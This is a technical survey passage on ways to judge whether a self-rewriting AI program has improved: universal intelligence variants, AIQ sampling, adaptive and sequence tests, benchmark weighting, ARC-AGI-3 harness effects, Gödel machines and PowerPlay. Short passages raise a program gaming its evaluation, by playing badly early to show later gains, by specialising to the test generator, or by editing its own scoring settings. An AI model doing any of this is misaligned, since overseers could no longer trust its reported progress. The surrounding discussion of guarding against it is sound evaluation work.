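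An ultrafilter is a list of the groups of voters that are large enough to win. The empty group never wins. A winning group still wins when more voters join it. For every group, either that group or everyone outside it wins. If two groups both win, the voters in both also form a winning group.

Under these conditions, exactly one of three things is true of any two agents A and B: A is better, B is better, or they tie. If B beats A in one winning group of environments and C beats B in another, then C beats A in every environment the two groups share. Those shared environments also form a winning group, so C is better than A. A program that accepted only rewrites that beat its current version could therefore never return to an earlier version.

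The useful ultrafilters are the "free" ones, in which no single environment decides the result. They exist, but logicians have proved that nobody can exhibit one, which is enough to make the method unusable as a test.

Comparing agents with a free ultrafilter would have another drawback even if someone could do it. No finite set of environments can decide the vote, so if the list contains each environment once, the tester can delete any finite number of them without changing the verdict. The tester could delete X, Y and every environment with a complexity below 100 bits, although these low-complexity environments almost completely determine an agent's universal intelligence. Any real test uses a finite number of environments, so its results would have no bearing on the verdict.

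The size of a win also has no effect on the vote. Beating a rival's reward by 10,000 in some environment counts the same as beating it by 0.00001. Alexander defends this by pointing out that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 gives an otherwise identical environment.

One of his theorems makes the method look especially odd for judging rewrites. Suppose a new version waits until A and B would act differently, then commits to one of them based on what it has seen. If it picks well, it earns 0.8 in X by acting as A and 0.9 in Y by acting as B. Its universal intelligence on the original machine is 0.228, higher than that of either parent. The vote, however, can only rank it equal to A or equal to B, because either the environments where it acts as A or those where it acts as B win the vote, and in the winning group it behaves the same as that parent.

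Finally, somebody still has to pick the ultrafilter and the list of environments, and a program that wins under one selection need not win under another. Alexander regards this as an advantage because different electorates might measure different types of intelligence. A list of games against chess programs, for example, would compare ability at chess. But for someone judging whether a rewrite improved a program, the verdict now depends on the choice of ultrafilter, as it previously depended on the choice of reference machine.

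### Outpredicting opponents

Hibbard proposed in 2011 to rank agents by the difficulty of the opponents they can beat. Alexander and Hibbard, in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, restate the proposal with a small correction. In each round of the game, a predictor and an evader choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The predictor wins the round if the digits match, and otherwise the evader wins. The predictor learns an evader if, after some finite number of rounds, it matches the evader's digit every time.

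Hibbard sorts the evaders into levels by running time. He uses another author's list of the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly the functions that a program can compute with loops whose length is fixed before they start. The first m functions on the list determine a time limit, and level m contains every evader whose running time eventually stays below it. An agent's score is the highest level at which it learns every evader.

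For every level there is a predictor that reaches it. The predictor goes through possible evader programs in order, discards those that don't fit the moves so far, and predicts the move that the first remaining program would make. Each wrong program can cause at most one error, and the true evader is on the list, so the errors eventually stop.

Unlike universal intelligence, the scale has no upper limit. For any predictor, one can easily build another that learns all the same evaders and at least one more. A self-improving program could keep moving up the scale in whole steps forever, instead of making ever smaller gains below a limit of 1.

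But no procedure can work out the scores, or even tell in general which of two predictors scores higher. Alexander and Hibbard's proof uses a program that predicts 1 until some unrelated calculation finishes, then switches to a much better method. Whether it beats a program that always predicts 1 depends on whether the calculation ever finishes, which no general method can determine. A program that rewrites itself could introduce the same kind of switch.

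The score also doesn't measure how quickly an agent learns. A rewrite that cuts early errors from a billion to ten doesn't change the score, because only the eventual result counts. And the levels depend on the order of the functions in the published list, which Alexander and Hibbard call somewhat arbitrary.

"Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate: Variations on Hibbard's Intelligence Measure" keeps Hibbard's idea of ranking agents by how fast their evaders' running times grow, but tries other ways of measuring that growth. One uses big-O notation, the usual way to classify running times in computer science. An agent belongs to the class O(n²) if it learns every evader whose running time grows no faster than a multiple of n². The classes overlap, since an evader in O(n²) is also in O(n³), so the result is a classification and not a number.

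Another variation measures growth with ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity (0, 1, 2 and so on, then ω, then ω + 1). Each ordinal up to some limit gets a reference function, and higher ordinals get faster-growing ones. At each step, the "slow-growing" hierarchy adds 1 to the previous function, while the "fast-growing" hierarchy applies the previous function repeatedly. Small steps distinguish more finely between weak predictors, while large ones can also rank stronger predictors. Building a hierarchy also requires choices at the infinite ordinals, and an unusual choice can change the hierarchy drastically.

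Alexander and Hibbard prove that no scale of real numbers can give a higher value to every faster-growing function and also have no upper limit. A scale with no upper limit would include functions with values above 1, 2, 3 and so on. One can construct a function that outgrows all of these, and its value would have to be larger than any real number. They suggest, more tentatively, that intelligence may have the same property, which is their reason for not measuring it with real numbers.

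### Guarantees about the long run

A different standard asks whether an agent eventually does as well as anyone could. Write $V^*_\nu(h_k)$ for the highest reward that any policy can still expect in environment ν after the history $h_k$ of the first k rounds, and $V^\pi_\nu(h_k)$ for what policy π can expect. The policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap between them shrinks to zero in every computable environment:

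$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\left(V^*_\nu(h_k)-V^\pi_\nu(h_k)\right) \to 0.$$

This definition doesn't use program lengths, so the choice of reference machine can't affect it. Leike and Hutter report that AIXI fails the standard and that BayesExp, a policy Tor Lattimore designed with extra exploration, meets it. The stronger standard requires the gap itself, not just its average, to shrink to zero in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy can meet it.

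Leike and Hutter doubt that the weak standard is a good one. The gap compares an agent with the best that is possible from its current position. An agent can therefore meet the standard by walking into a trap, a part of the environment with very low rewards and no way out, where doing as well as possible is easy. Meeting the standard also takes an enormous amount of exploration, and BayesExp has to take actions that its own model predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

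The results are better for an agent that considers only environments where no mistake is permanent. Leike and Hutter describe a class of environments where the agent sees the full state and can always return to any state. A Bayesian agent whose prior covers only that class, and which looks increasingly far ahead over time, meets even the strong standard. A dogmatic prior can't make it expect hell, because the class doesn't contain hell. AIXI has no such guarantee, even if its actual environment belongs to the class, because its prior covers all computable environments, including hell. A dogmatic prior can still keep it in a loop with little reward.

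The standard is poorly suited to judging a rewrite because it is a yes-or-no property of an infinite future. Suppose program A needs 1,000 rounds to learn each environment, program B needs only 10, and both act perfectly afterwards. After a million rounds, their average gaps are at most 0.001 and 0.00001, and both keep shrinking to zero. Both programs therefore meet the standard, although B learns a hundred times as fast.

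## Estimating the score by sampling random environments

Universal intelligence is uncomputable, but a tester can estimate it by sampling. The tester draws environments at random, favoring simple ones, runs versions A and B in them and compares their average rewards. Because the runs have a fixed length, a version that learns sooner gets more reward, a difference that long-run guarantees don't capture.

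Legg and Veness built AIQ this way in 2011. Its environments are programs in BF, a deliberately tiny programming language. A BF program works on a row of cells, each holding a small number. Its eight instructions move a pointer left or right along the row, raise or lower the number under it, read a symbol, write a symbol, and open or close a loop. Legg and Veness added a ninth that puts a random number in a cell, so that environments can involve chance. In each round, the program reads the agent's latest action and some earlier ones, then writes one symbol for the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and another for the observation.

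The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw symbols at random until an end-of-program marker comes up.
2. Delete code that does nothing, such as a step right followed by a step left. Throw the program away if it cannot both read and write, or if it needs more than 1,000 computing steps in any round.
3. Run the agent in this environment for a fixed number of rounds and average its reward.
4. Run it again with every reward negated.
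5. Repeat with fresh programs, typically 10,000 of them, and average all the results.

Suppose a three-instruction environment program reads the latest action and writes it out twice, as reward and as observation. If the symbols run from 0 to 4, action 4 earns 100 and action 0 earns −100. An agent that tries each action soon settles on 4, or on 0 in the run where rewards are negated. An agent that always plays 4 earns 100 in one run and −100 in the other, so it averages zero. So does any agent that ignores its rewards, which is the symmetry that Alexander and colleagues ask of a reference machine.

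AIQ departs from Legg and Hutter's definition in a few ways. Step 2 sets a time limit because no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish, so AIQ treats endless programs and slow ones alike. About 90% of BF programs stay within the limit. AIQ also drops the cap on total reward, since nobody can check whether a random program respects it. Legg and Veness decided against discounting because it gives the least weight to the late rounds, when the agent has usually learnt the most.

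### Why nobody has to measure complexity

Sampling avoids the need to calculate the uncomputable program lengths in Legg and Hutter's weights. If a tester generates a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, each extra bit halves the chance of drawing that program. Short programs are therefore drawn more often, in proportion to the weights the formula would have given them, so the tester can take an unweighted average of the scores.

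In the running example, X had a program of 2 bits and Y one of 5 bits. Out of 10,000 draws, about 2,500 would be X and about 312 would be Y. A earns 0.2 more than B each time X is drawn and 0.7 less each time Y is drawn, so A's total lead is about 281, or 0.028 per draw. The tester gets the same lead as the weighted sum gave, without knowing either program's length.

Sampling differs slightly from Legg and Hutter's formula because it counts every program that produces an environment, not only the shortest, though the shortest still contributes most. Sampling also takes far less computation than measuring complexity by searching through programs, as an older test, the C-test, did. Legg and Veness note that finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program that way meant running over two trillion others.

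The drawback is that the tester knows only the length of one program for each sampled environment, not the environment's complexity. If B beats A, the tester can say whether the gain came mostly from long programs or short ones, but a long program may produce a simple environment.

### Running both versions in the same environments

An average over random environments is noisy, and the noise can easily be larger than the effect of a rewrite. Legg and Veness recommend that a designer deciding whether to accept a new version of an agent run both versions in the same sampled environments and estimate the difference between them directly. Statisticians call this method common random numbers. If the sample happens to contain many easy environments, both versions benefit and the difference hardly changes.

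Let the reward of each version vary from one environment to the next with a standard deviation of σ, let ρ be the correlation between the two versions' rewards, and let N be the number of environments. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{N}}.$$

With separate samples, ρ is zero, so for σ = 50 points and N = 10,000 the standard error of the difference is 0.71 points. With a shared sample and a correlation of 0.9, it falls to 0.22. A rewrite that gains one point would be only 1.4 standard errors above zero with separate samples, which could easily be luck. With a shared sample it would be 4.5 standard errors above zero, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

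| Correlation between A and B | Standard error with 10,000 environments | Environments needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 2,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 200 |

The technique works best for small rewrites, which leave most behaviour unchanged and so keep the correlation high. This suits self-improvement by many small steps. But the number of environments needed still grows with the square of the precision. At a correlation of 0.9, the tester needs to run 200,000 environments for a gain of 0.1 points to be two standard errors above zero. If the versions explore at random, the tester should also give both the same random numbers, since otherwise two identical programs would score differently.

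Legg and Veness used three other techniques to speed up the estimate. Running on many processors made it about ten times faster, and stratified sampling made it about four times faster. Stratified sampling groups programs by length and by the symbol patterns they contain, spends more runs on the groups where rewards vary most, and corrects the average for the uneven sampling. In a test of one of the learning agents, it cut the share of programs with at most 10 symbols from almost 40% to 20% and sampled more programs of 20 to 40 symbols instead. The negated second run usually gave less than a 1.5-fold gain.

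More runs reduce only the sampling error. The standard error of 0.22 measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the score on BF, and a tester who ran a billion environments would still not know the score on another reference machine.

### The results of 2011 and the attempts to repeat them

Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent. The Random agent picks its actions at random. Freq tracks the average reward for each action and ignores its observations. Q(0) is ordinary Q-learning, which keeps a table of how good each action is after each observation. Q(λ) also credits earlier actions for a reward, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by building a model of the environment and simulating possible futures. In runs of 100,000 rounds with 5 symbols, the scores rose in the order listed here.

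All of these agents are far weaker than current systems, so their ranking is useful today only as a check that the estimate behaves sensibly. The check is fairly weak because the agents differ as plainly as those on Legg and Hutter's ladder. Legg and Veness also tried many settings for each learning agent and reported the best, and choosing the best of many versions on one test tends to inflate its score.

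In shorter runs every agent scored lower, but only MC-AIXI, which learns slowly, dropped in the ranking. Legg and Veness tried and failed to modify it to do as well in short runs. They also varied its context depth, which sets how much of the recent past its predictions can use. In runs of 50,000 rounds the score seemed to level off at a depth of 8, though the error bars were too wide to be sure, and they suspected that deeper contexts might help only in longer runs.

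The ranking came out much the same with 2, 10 and 20 symbols, though all the agents learned more slowly when they had more actions and observations. Swapping the order of reward and observation, lengthening the observations or raising the time limit made no important difference. All of these are variations on BF. Legg and Veness call their result a single data point, but find it somewhat reassuring that BF was the first reference machine they tried, not one picked from several.

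In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) repeated the experiments. Freq and the three Q-learning agents scored close to the original figures, but MC-AIXI did not. As in the original, changing the number of possible observations made no difference to the pattern. Changing the number of actions had some effect, which contradicts the original results. Vadinský still judged the test reliable overall, but added that it may be too simple to separate stronger agents and that testing an agent with many settings takes a lot of computing. In a survey published the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, he called AIQ the most suitable practical candidate among tests of machine intelligence, despite known limitations.

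The disagreement over MC-AIXI is a problem for using the score to judge rewrites, because MC-AIXI was the agent in the test closest to a program that might usefully rewrite itself. It was the most sophisticated agent and had the most to adjust, whereas the agents whose scores did replicate are simple tables.

Later work turned to deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, compared two such methods, VPG and PPO, with Q-learning. Given enough training, all three reached a similar maximum. In short runs their scores differed widely, with VPG and PPO starting lower and PPO learning faster than VPG. Here too, whether a rewrite counts as an improvement could depend on the length of the run. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025), in *Initial Evaluation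 of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, extended this work to a deep version of Q-learning.

### Tests that adapt to the examinee

A year before AIQ, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) proposed an "anytime test" in *Measuring universal intelligence*. A tester could stop it at any moment and still get a score, which would be more accurate the longer the test ran. It was meant for any examinee, from an animal to a future machine, at any speed and level of ability.

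Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reasoned that a small sample and short runs can give a reliable score only if no run is wasted. Each environment must therefore react at once to what the agent does, separate good agents from bad ones, and be balanced, so that an agent acting at random has an expected score of zero. They replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure and gave complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter do. The anytime test adapts to the examinee's level, as some computerised exams do, so that it spends little time on environments that are far too easy or too hard. They defined four tests in all, which differ in whether they adapt and whether they take into account the time the examinee takes.

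Adaptive tests work poorly with common random numbers. If B does better than A, the test soon gives them different environments, so the same random choices no longer affect both results. The tester could adapt the test to A and then run B on the same environments, but those would suit A's level better than B's.

*Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) describes the first implementation, which used small worlds of 2 to 9 cells with random connections between them. Two characters, Good and Evil, walk through the cells, each repeating a fixed, randomly generated sequence of moves. Good leaves rewards behind and Evil leaves punishments. Every cell can be reached from every other, and no sequence of actions can trap the agent in a situation where its choices no longer matter.

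That last condition excludes Leike and Hutter's environment with a heaven and a hell, as well as every real situation where a mistake can be irreversible. A program that rewrote itself to be more careful about such mistakes would therefore not score higher for it.

In one world of 8 cells, an agent that moved at random averaged 0. A "follower" that stepped towards Good whenever Good was next to it averaged about 0.5, and an "oracle" that was given Good's next position reached about 0.83. Q-learning slowly overtook the follower and levelled off at about 0.625. Over 300 worlds of 3, 6 and 9 cells, Q-learning's score fell markedly as the worlds became more complex, while the other three agents' scores hardly changed.

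In a related experiment, the same group tested people in the small worlds. Legg and Veness report that people did no better than simple Q-learning. They suspect this is because the worlds have random patterns of rewards, which algorithms handle well and people don't. People can use little of their general knowledge in such worlds. Q-learning may also have benefited from tuning that people didn't have. In the machine-only study, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had picked its two settings as the best of 400 combinations on worlds of this type.

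Or people may really be unremarkable on this scale, a possibility Legg and Hutter had allowed for. Either way, a program could rewrite itself, go from below the human level on such a test to above it, and still be unable to do most of what people do.

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, proposed sampling games in place of arbitrary programs and made the score depend on the time an agent takes. A rewrite that only makes a program faster would then count as an improvement. They rejected dividing reward by computing time, because a program that acts at random extremely fast could then score very highly. Instead, each agent gets a fixed budget of time per game. It uses as much of the budget as it chooses for practice, then declares itself ready, and only the average result of the games after that counts. An agent that learns by trial and error can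 use most of its budget on practice, and one that works everything out in advance can skip it. The declaration also stops a program from playing badly on purpose at the start to show a large improvement later.

### Sequence tests for language models

AIQ runs an agent through thousands of interactive rounds, which suits small learning programs. Tests of language models that draw on the same theory mostly use a simpler task, finding the rule behind a sequence. This task leaves out exploration, which matters in the full definition of intelligence. Legg and Veness noted the same gap in the C-test, the ancestor of these tests, because a fixed sequence gives an agent nothing to explore.

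The 1998 C-test generated letter sequences with short programs and graded each by the shortest program that a search could find. It admitted only sequences with one defensible continuation. The series a, b, b, c, c fails this condition because two about equally simple rules continue it differently. Writing the nth letter n times gives c next, while writing a once and each later letter twice gives d.

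SuperARC, a recent test for language models, revives much of this programme with sequences of increasing algorithmic complexity. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) describes it as grading how well a model compresses and predicts, against approximate estimates of complexity. Hernández-Orallo (2026), who presents a rival test in *Artificiality's First Exam*, reports that its main finding was that models asked for the rule behind a sequence mostly give the equivalent of "print the sequence". He criticises SuperARC for using a fixed stock of sequences, most of them binary, and for not requiring each to have only one defensible continuation. The second is a real weakness for judging a rewrite, because a program can raise its score on a series with two good continuations just by changing which one it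 prefers.

Instead of sampling, Ozelim and Zenil ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on F, a machine related to BF that has five instructions. They weighted the programs by length to calculate the exact probability of each answer, given some examples of a hidden program's inputs and outputs. They compared these probabilities with the ones that language models assign. On their scale, the worst possible predictor scores 0, guessing at random among 0, 1 and "end" scores one half, and the exact probabilities score 1.

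Some models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly. But Ozelim and Zenil could inspect 46 sets of model probabilities, and 45 of them were farther from the exact ones than random guessing was. Larger models were more accurate but no closer to the exact probabilities. Ozelim and Zenil warn against calling this irrational, because the prompts contain nothing about F or its weighting of programs, and a different expectation of "a fixed program" may be reasonable.

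Their study also shows a bias that comes from the machine. F starts with a row of zeros, so on the unmodified machine the first symbol of the output was a 1 only 27.8% of the time. Ozelim and Zenil corrected this by pairing each task with a copy that swaps 0 and 1. Most biases of this kind are harder to see, so nobody could be expected to remove them all. And because accuracy and closeness to F diverged so widely, a rewrite could raise a model's accuracy and leave it no closer to F, or even farther away.

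Hernández-Orallo uses a language model as the reference machine. A "program" is a phrase in ordinary language, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", which the model carries out. Its length in bits depends on how improbable the phrase is under the model, given the part of the sequence already shown. The difficulty of a question is that length plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (word-pieces) the model writes to carry out the program. Each extra bit doubles the search needed to find the answer. Difficulties computed with a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, had a rank correlation of −0.79 with the success of twelve language models on the questions. None of the twelve answered the hardest questions.

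Grading questions with a language model suits comparisons between successive versions of a program. A tester can write new questions at a known difficulty before any program can solve them, so the scale doesn't run out as the program improves. But the tester now has to choose a model instead of a reference machine, and what counts as simple depends on the text that model was trained on. The tester must also keep the model fixed. If a program that improves its own language model also used it to grade the questions, each rewrite would change the scale.

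*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) also uses the name AIQ, but for a benchmark modelled on a human IQ test, with vocabulary and algebra questions instead of random environments.

### Using such a test to accept or reject a change

Legg and Veness had an agent's designer in mind, not an agent that judges its own rewrites. In all the experiments described above, people built and compared the agents. There seems to be no published report of a program using AIQ, the anytime test or one of the sequence tests to accept or reject a change to itself. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) connects this family of measurements with self-improvement, but in an argument that language models will not improve themselves without building symbolic models.

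Computing time is one likely reason. Running 10,000 environments for 100,000 rounds each takes a billion actions. That is feasible for a small table-based learner, but a language model that needs one second per action would take about 32 years, or 12 days on a thousand parallel copies, and the negated runs would double that. A tester could instead run 2,000 environments for 1,000 rounds each, or two million actions, which a thousand copies would finish in about half an hour. At a correlation of 0.9, the tester could still detect gains of about one point, though short runs favour programs that learn quickly.

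Sampling has a clear advantage for a gate because new environments take almost no effort to generate. The tester can draw a fresh set for every decision, so a program can't pass by memorising the last one. But the program can still specialise in the kind of environment the generator produces. *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) gives an example, using a task in which a model must write a short program that reproduces a given sequence. Models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on synthetic sequences, beat much larger models of the time by more than 40% on sequences of that kind but struggled on real data.

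Legg and Veness expected that on a reference machine like Lisp, a programming language built around lists, the fastest way to raise an agent's AIQ would be to make it good with lists. A program that kept only the rewrites that raised its AIQ would be under the same pressure to become good at short BF programs.

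## Scoring versions on a fixed distribution of tasks

People who build self-improving systems usually choose the test tasks by hand, which is one way to avoid rewarding skill at short BF programs. A benchmark is the most familiar example of a hand-chosen task distribution.

### The same sum over a finite list

A program's score on a benchmark is

$$S(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,V_i^{\pi}, \qquad w_1 + \cdots + w_n = 1.$$

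Here $V_i^{\pi}$ is the value of policy π on task i, for example its chance of solving the task, and $w_i$ is the task's weight. The formula has the same form as universal intelligence, but it covers n tasks instead of infinitely many computable environments, and people choose the weights. Schaul and colleagues note that any single score for many environments needs a weight for each of them. They also point out that Legg and Hutter's formula still measures intelligence when limited to a domain of interest, such as tasks people are good at.

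Many benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved. This gives every task the same weight, but it isn't neutral between kinds of task. If 400 of 500 tasks ask for a repair to an existing program and 100 ask for a new program, repairs together have a weight of 0.8 because somebody happened to collect more of them.

With a finite list of tasks, testers don't have to measure program lengths, and any two who use the same tasks and weights will get the same score apart from chance. One version can also score higher than another whatever positive weights people choose, if it does at least as well on every task and better on some. That can't happen over all computable environments, because there is a "buddy environment" that rewards the weaker version for acting as it does. A finite list includes such an environment only if somebody puts it there.

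Tasks that are not on the list don't affect the score, so it gives no direct evidence about them. A theorem in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (Montañez, Hayase and colleagues, 2019) gives a general reason why somebody has to decide which tasks matter. The paper treats learning as a search for a target among a finite number of possibilities. An algorithm's bias towards a target is how much more likely its guesses are to hit that target than random guesses. The theorem states that an algorithm's biases towards all targets of the same size add up to zero. Suppose a prize lies in one of four boxes, and a searcher opens box 1 with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Its bias is +0.45 towards box 1 and −0.15 towards each of the other three. A rewrite can make the searcher better at finding prizes in box 1 only by making it worse, by the same total amount,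 at finding them elsewhere. Whether the rewrite is an improvement depends on where people expect the prizes to be.

### Two sets of weights, two verdicts

In the running example, let X and Y now be families of tasks instead of single environments. The tasks in X are to repair existing programs, and the tasks in Y are to write new ones. Version A solves 80% of the tasks in X and 20% of those in Y, while version B solves 60% and 90%.

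| Weight of X | Weight of Y | A's score | B's score | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | B |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.66 | A |

B scores higher whenever the weight of X is below 7/9, or about 0.78. The choice of weight is as arbitrary as the choice of reference machine, but people can see the weight and argue about it.

Suppose a company's records show that 80% of the requests its programmers receive are for repairs. That is a reason to weight repairs at 0.8 and new programs at 0.2, and A then wins narrowly. But if a new program takes five times as long as a repair, new programs account for about 56% of the hours worked, and weighting by hours gives B the higher score, 0.77 to 0.47. The choice of weights depends on whether the company wants to answer as many requests as possible or save as many hours as possible, which its managers can decide. Nobody could decide in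 the same way whether a Turing machine with 4 states and 6 symbols is a better standard of simplicity than some other machine.

If a tester publishes the scores for X and Y separately, readers can apply their own weights. They can't do this with universal intelligence, because nobody can list the scores for infinitely many environments.

### What to fix before the change

Unless one version does at least as well as the other on every task, some weights will favour version A and others will favour version B. Anyone who chooses the weights, or makes several other decisions, after seeing the results can therefore choose which version scores higher.

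| Fix in advance | How a later choice could change the verdict |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Dropping the tasks that B fails raises B's score |
| Weights | Going from 0.5/0.5 to 0.8/0.2 turns a win for B into a win for A |
| Scoring rule | Partial credit may favour one version, and all-or-nothing marking the other |
| Budget | A higher limit favours the version that makes more attempts |
| Harness | Better memory between steps can multiply a score |
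| Acceptance rule | Lowering the margin lets in a gain that chance could explain |

The tester should also store all six where the program cannot edit them.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark illustrates how much the scoring rule can matter. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit body that runs tests and competitions for AI systems, describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The benchmark consists of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players get no instructions, so they must discover how each game works and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels. If a typical human tester finished a level in h actions and the AI system takes a, the system earns

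$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2},$$

with a cap on the extra credit for beating the human. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. The foundation gives reasons for both choices. Early levels are easy and sometimes yield to luck, and without the square, a system that needed twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit.

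These reasons are sensible, but other sensible choices could change which version scores higher. Suppose version A finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as the human, while version B matches the human on the first three levels and fails the other two. With the square, A scores 25% and B scores 40%. Without it, A scores 50% and B still scores 40%.

ARC-AGI-3 allows a system five times the human number of actions on each level, then ends the attempt. This cutoff removes little credit, because a system that needed that many actions would earn only 4% for the level. The limit does not apply to the model's reasoning between moves.

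For a self-improving program, the budget should cover computing as well, so that extra attempts don't pass for greater ability.

### One model and two harnesses

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day in September 2026, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, on the same set of games.

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features built by the model's developer to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the earlier part of long conversations. The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so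 a fair comparison has to use the same effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, the change of harness was worth about 36 points, and at high effort about 45.

The choice of harness can also change which of two versions looks better. If B differs from A only in having its reasoning effort raised from none to low, B scores half as much as A on the Standard harness and slightly more than A on the Provider Adapter. The differences on the Provider Adapter are small enough to be chance, but the large loss on the Standard harness would mislead anyone who meant to run the program with the Provider Adapter.

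Comparing scores from different harnesses can overstate progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, though Sol was tested on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, a gain of 55 points over Sol. The other 37 points of the apparent 92-point gain came from the change of harness.

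In July, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the harness held its models' scores down. At the time, the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the old moves raised Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that testers should use these settings because its products do. ARC Prize argues that a shared interface makes models comparable, and that a future general intelligence should manage with it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, with labels.

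Harnesses that people design around particular games are even less informative. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness that Duke University researchers had built while working with three of the public games. On a variant of a fourth game, the model scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On a fifth game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The foundation therefore keeps such harnesses off its official leaderboard.

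Someone comparing A and B can run each version in both harnesses. If B scores higher in only one, the claim that B is better holds only for that harness.

### Accepting a rewrite only with a proof

The last thing to specify is the rule for accepting a change. The strictest is the Gödel machine's requirement of a proof, which Schmidhuber set out in *Gödel Machines* (2003).

The machine begins with an ordinary program for solving problems, a program that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, the costs and rewards, what the designer assumes about the environment, and the goal. A typical goal is the utility function

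$$u(s, \mathit{Env}) = \mathbf{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\;\middle|\; s, \mathit{Env}\right].$$

This is the total reward r the machine can expect from the present time t to the end of its life T, given its own state s and the state of the environment. The subscript μ stands for the probabilities of the environment's reactions, which the axioms may specify only loosely.

For each candidate rewrite, the searcher tries to prove that running it now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. If it finds a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher and the rule for accepting rewrites. The machine evaluates each rewrite with its present utility function, which is the safe choice in Everitt and colleagues' analysis.

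A program that leaves its code alone keeps searching for something better. So a proof that the present rewrite beats leaving the code alone also proves that it beats waiting for a later one. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, assuming the axioms are consistent, but it is optimal only relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial search method.

Universal intelligence ignores speed, but the rule credits a gain in speed because time passes while the machine computes and the axioms can attach a penalty to each instruction. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. It may be easy to prove that the rewrite is worth the time it takes, without calculating the utility of making it or of not making it.

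The designer's assumptions about the environment play the same role as the weights in a benchmark. In the running example, suppose the axioms give the success rates of A and B and state that at least a quarter of all future tasks will be new programs. B then solves at least 2.5 more tasks in every hundred than A, and the machine can prove that it should switch if this gain exceeds what it loses by switching. If the axiom allows a smaller share of new programs, there may be no such proof.

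For programs built on language models, nobody can write down axioms from which the success rates would follow. Schmidhuber shows that even a machine with unlimited computing power must pass over improvements it cannot prove, because any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. A real machine also passes over improvements whose proofs are too long for it to find. The rule therefore may never accept a good change, although it never accepts a bad one if the axioms are true.

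### Accepting a rewrite that loses nothing

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed a rule that needs neither a utility function nor weights. PowerPlay is a method for training a problem solver that invents its own tasks. At step i it looks for a new task $T_i$ and a modified solver $s_i$ such that

- the old solver $s_{i-1}$ cannot solve $T_i$;
- the new solver $s_i$ can solve $T_i$;
- the new solver can still solve every earlier task $T_1, \ldots, T_{i-1}$.

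Each accepted version solves every task on the list so far, including one that its predecessor could not solve. It therefore scores higher than its predecessor under any positive weights on those tasks, and the program can never return to an earlier version.

A task may include limits on the solver's running time and length, so solving an old task faster can count as a new task. Schmidhuber suggests requiring a minimum gain in efficiency to prevent an endless series of tiny speedups. The method selects the pair of task and solver that it can find and check most quickly. At first the task can be as trivial as copying the input to the output. Such tasks stop counting once the solver can do them without further change.

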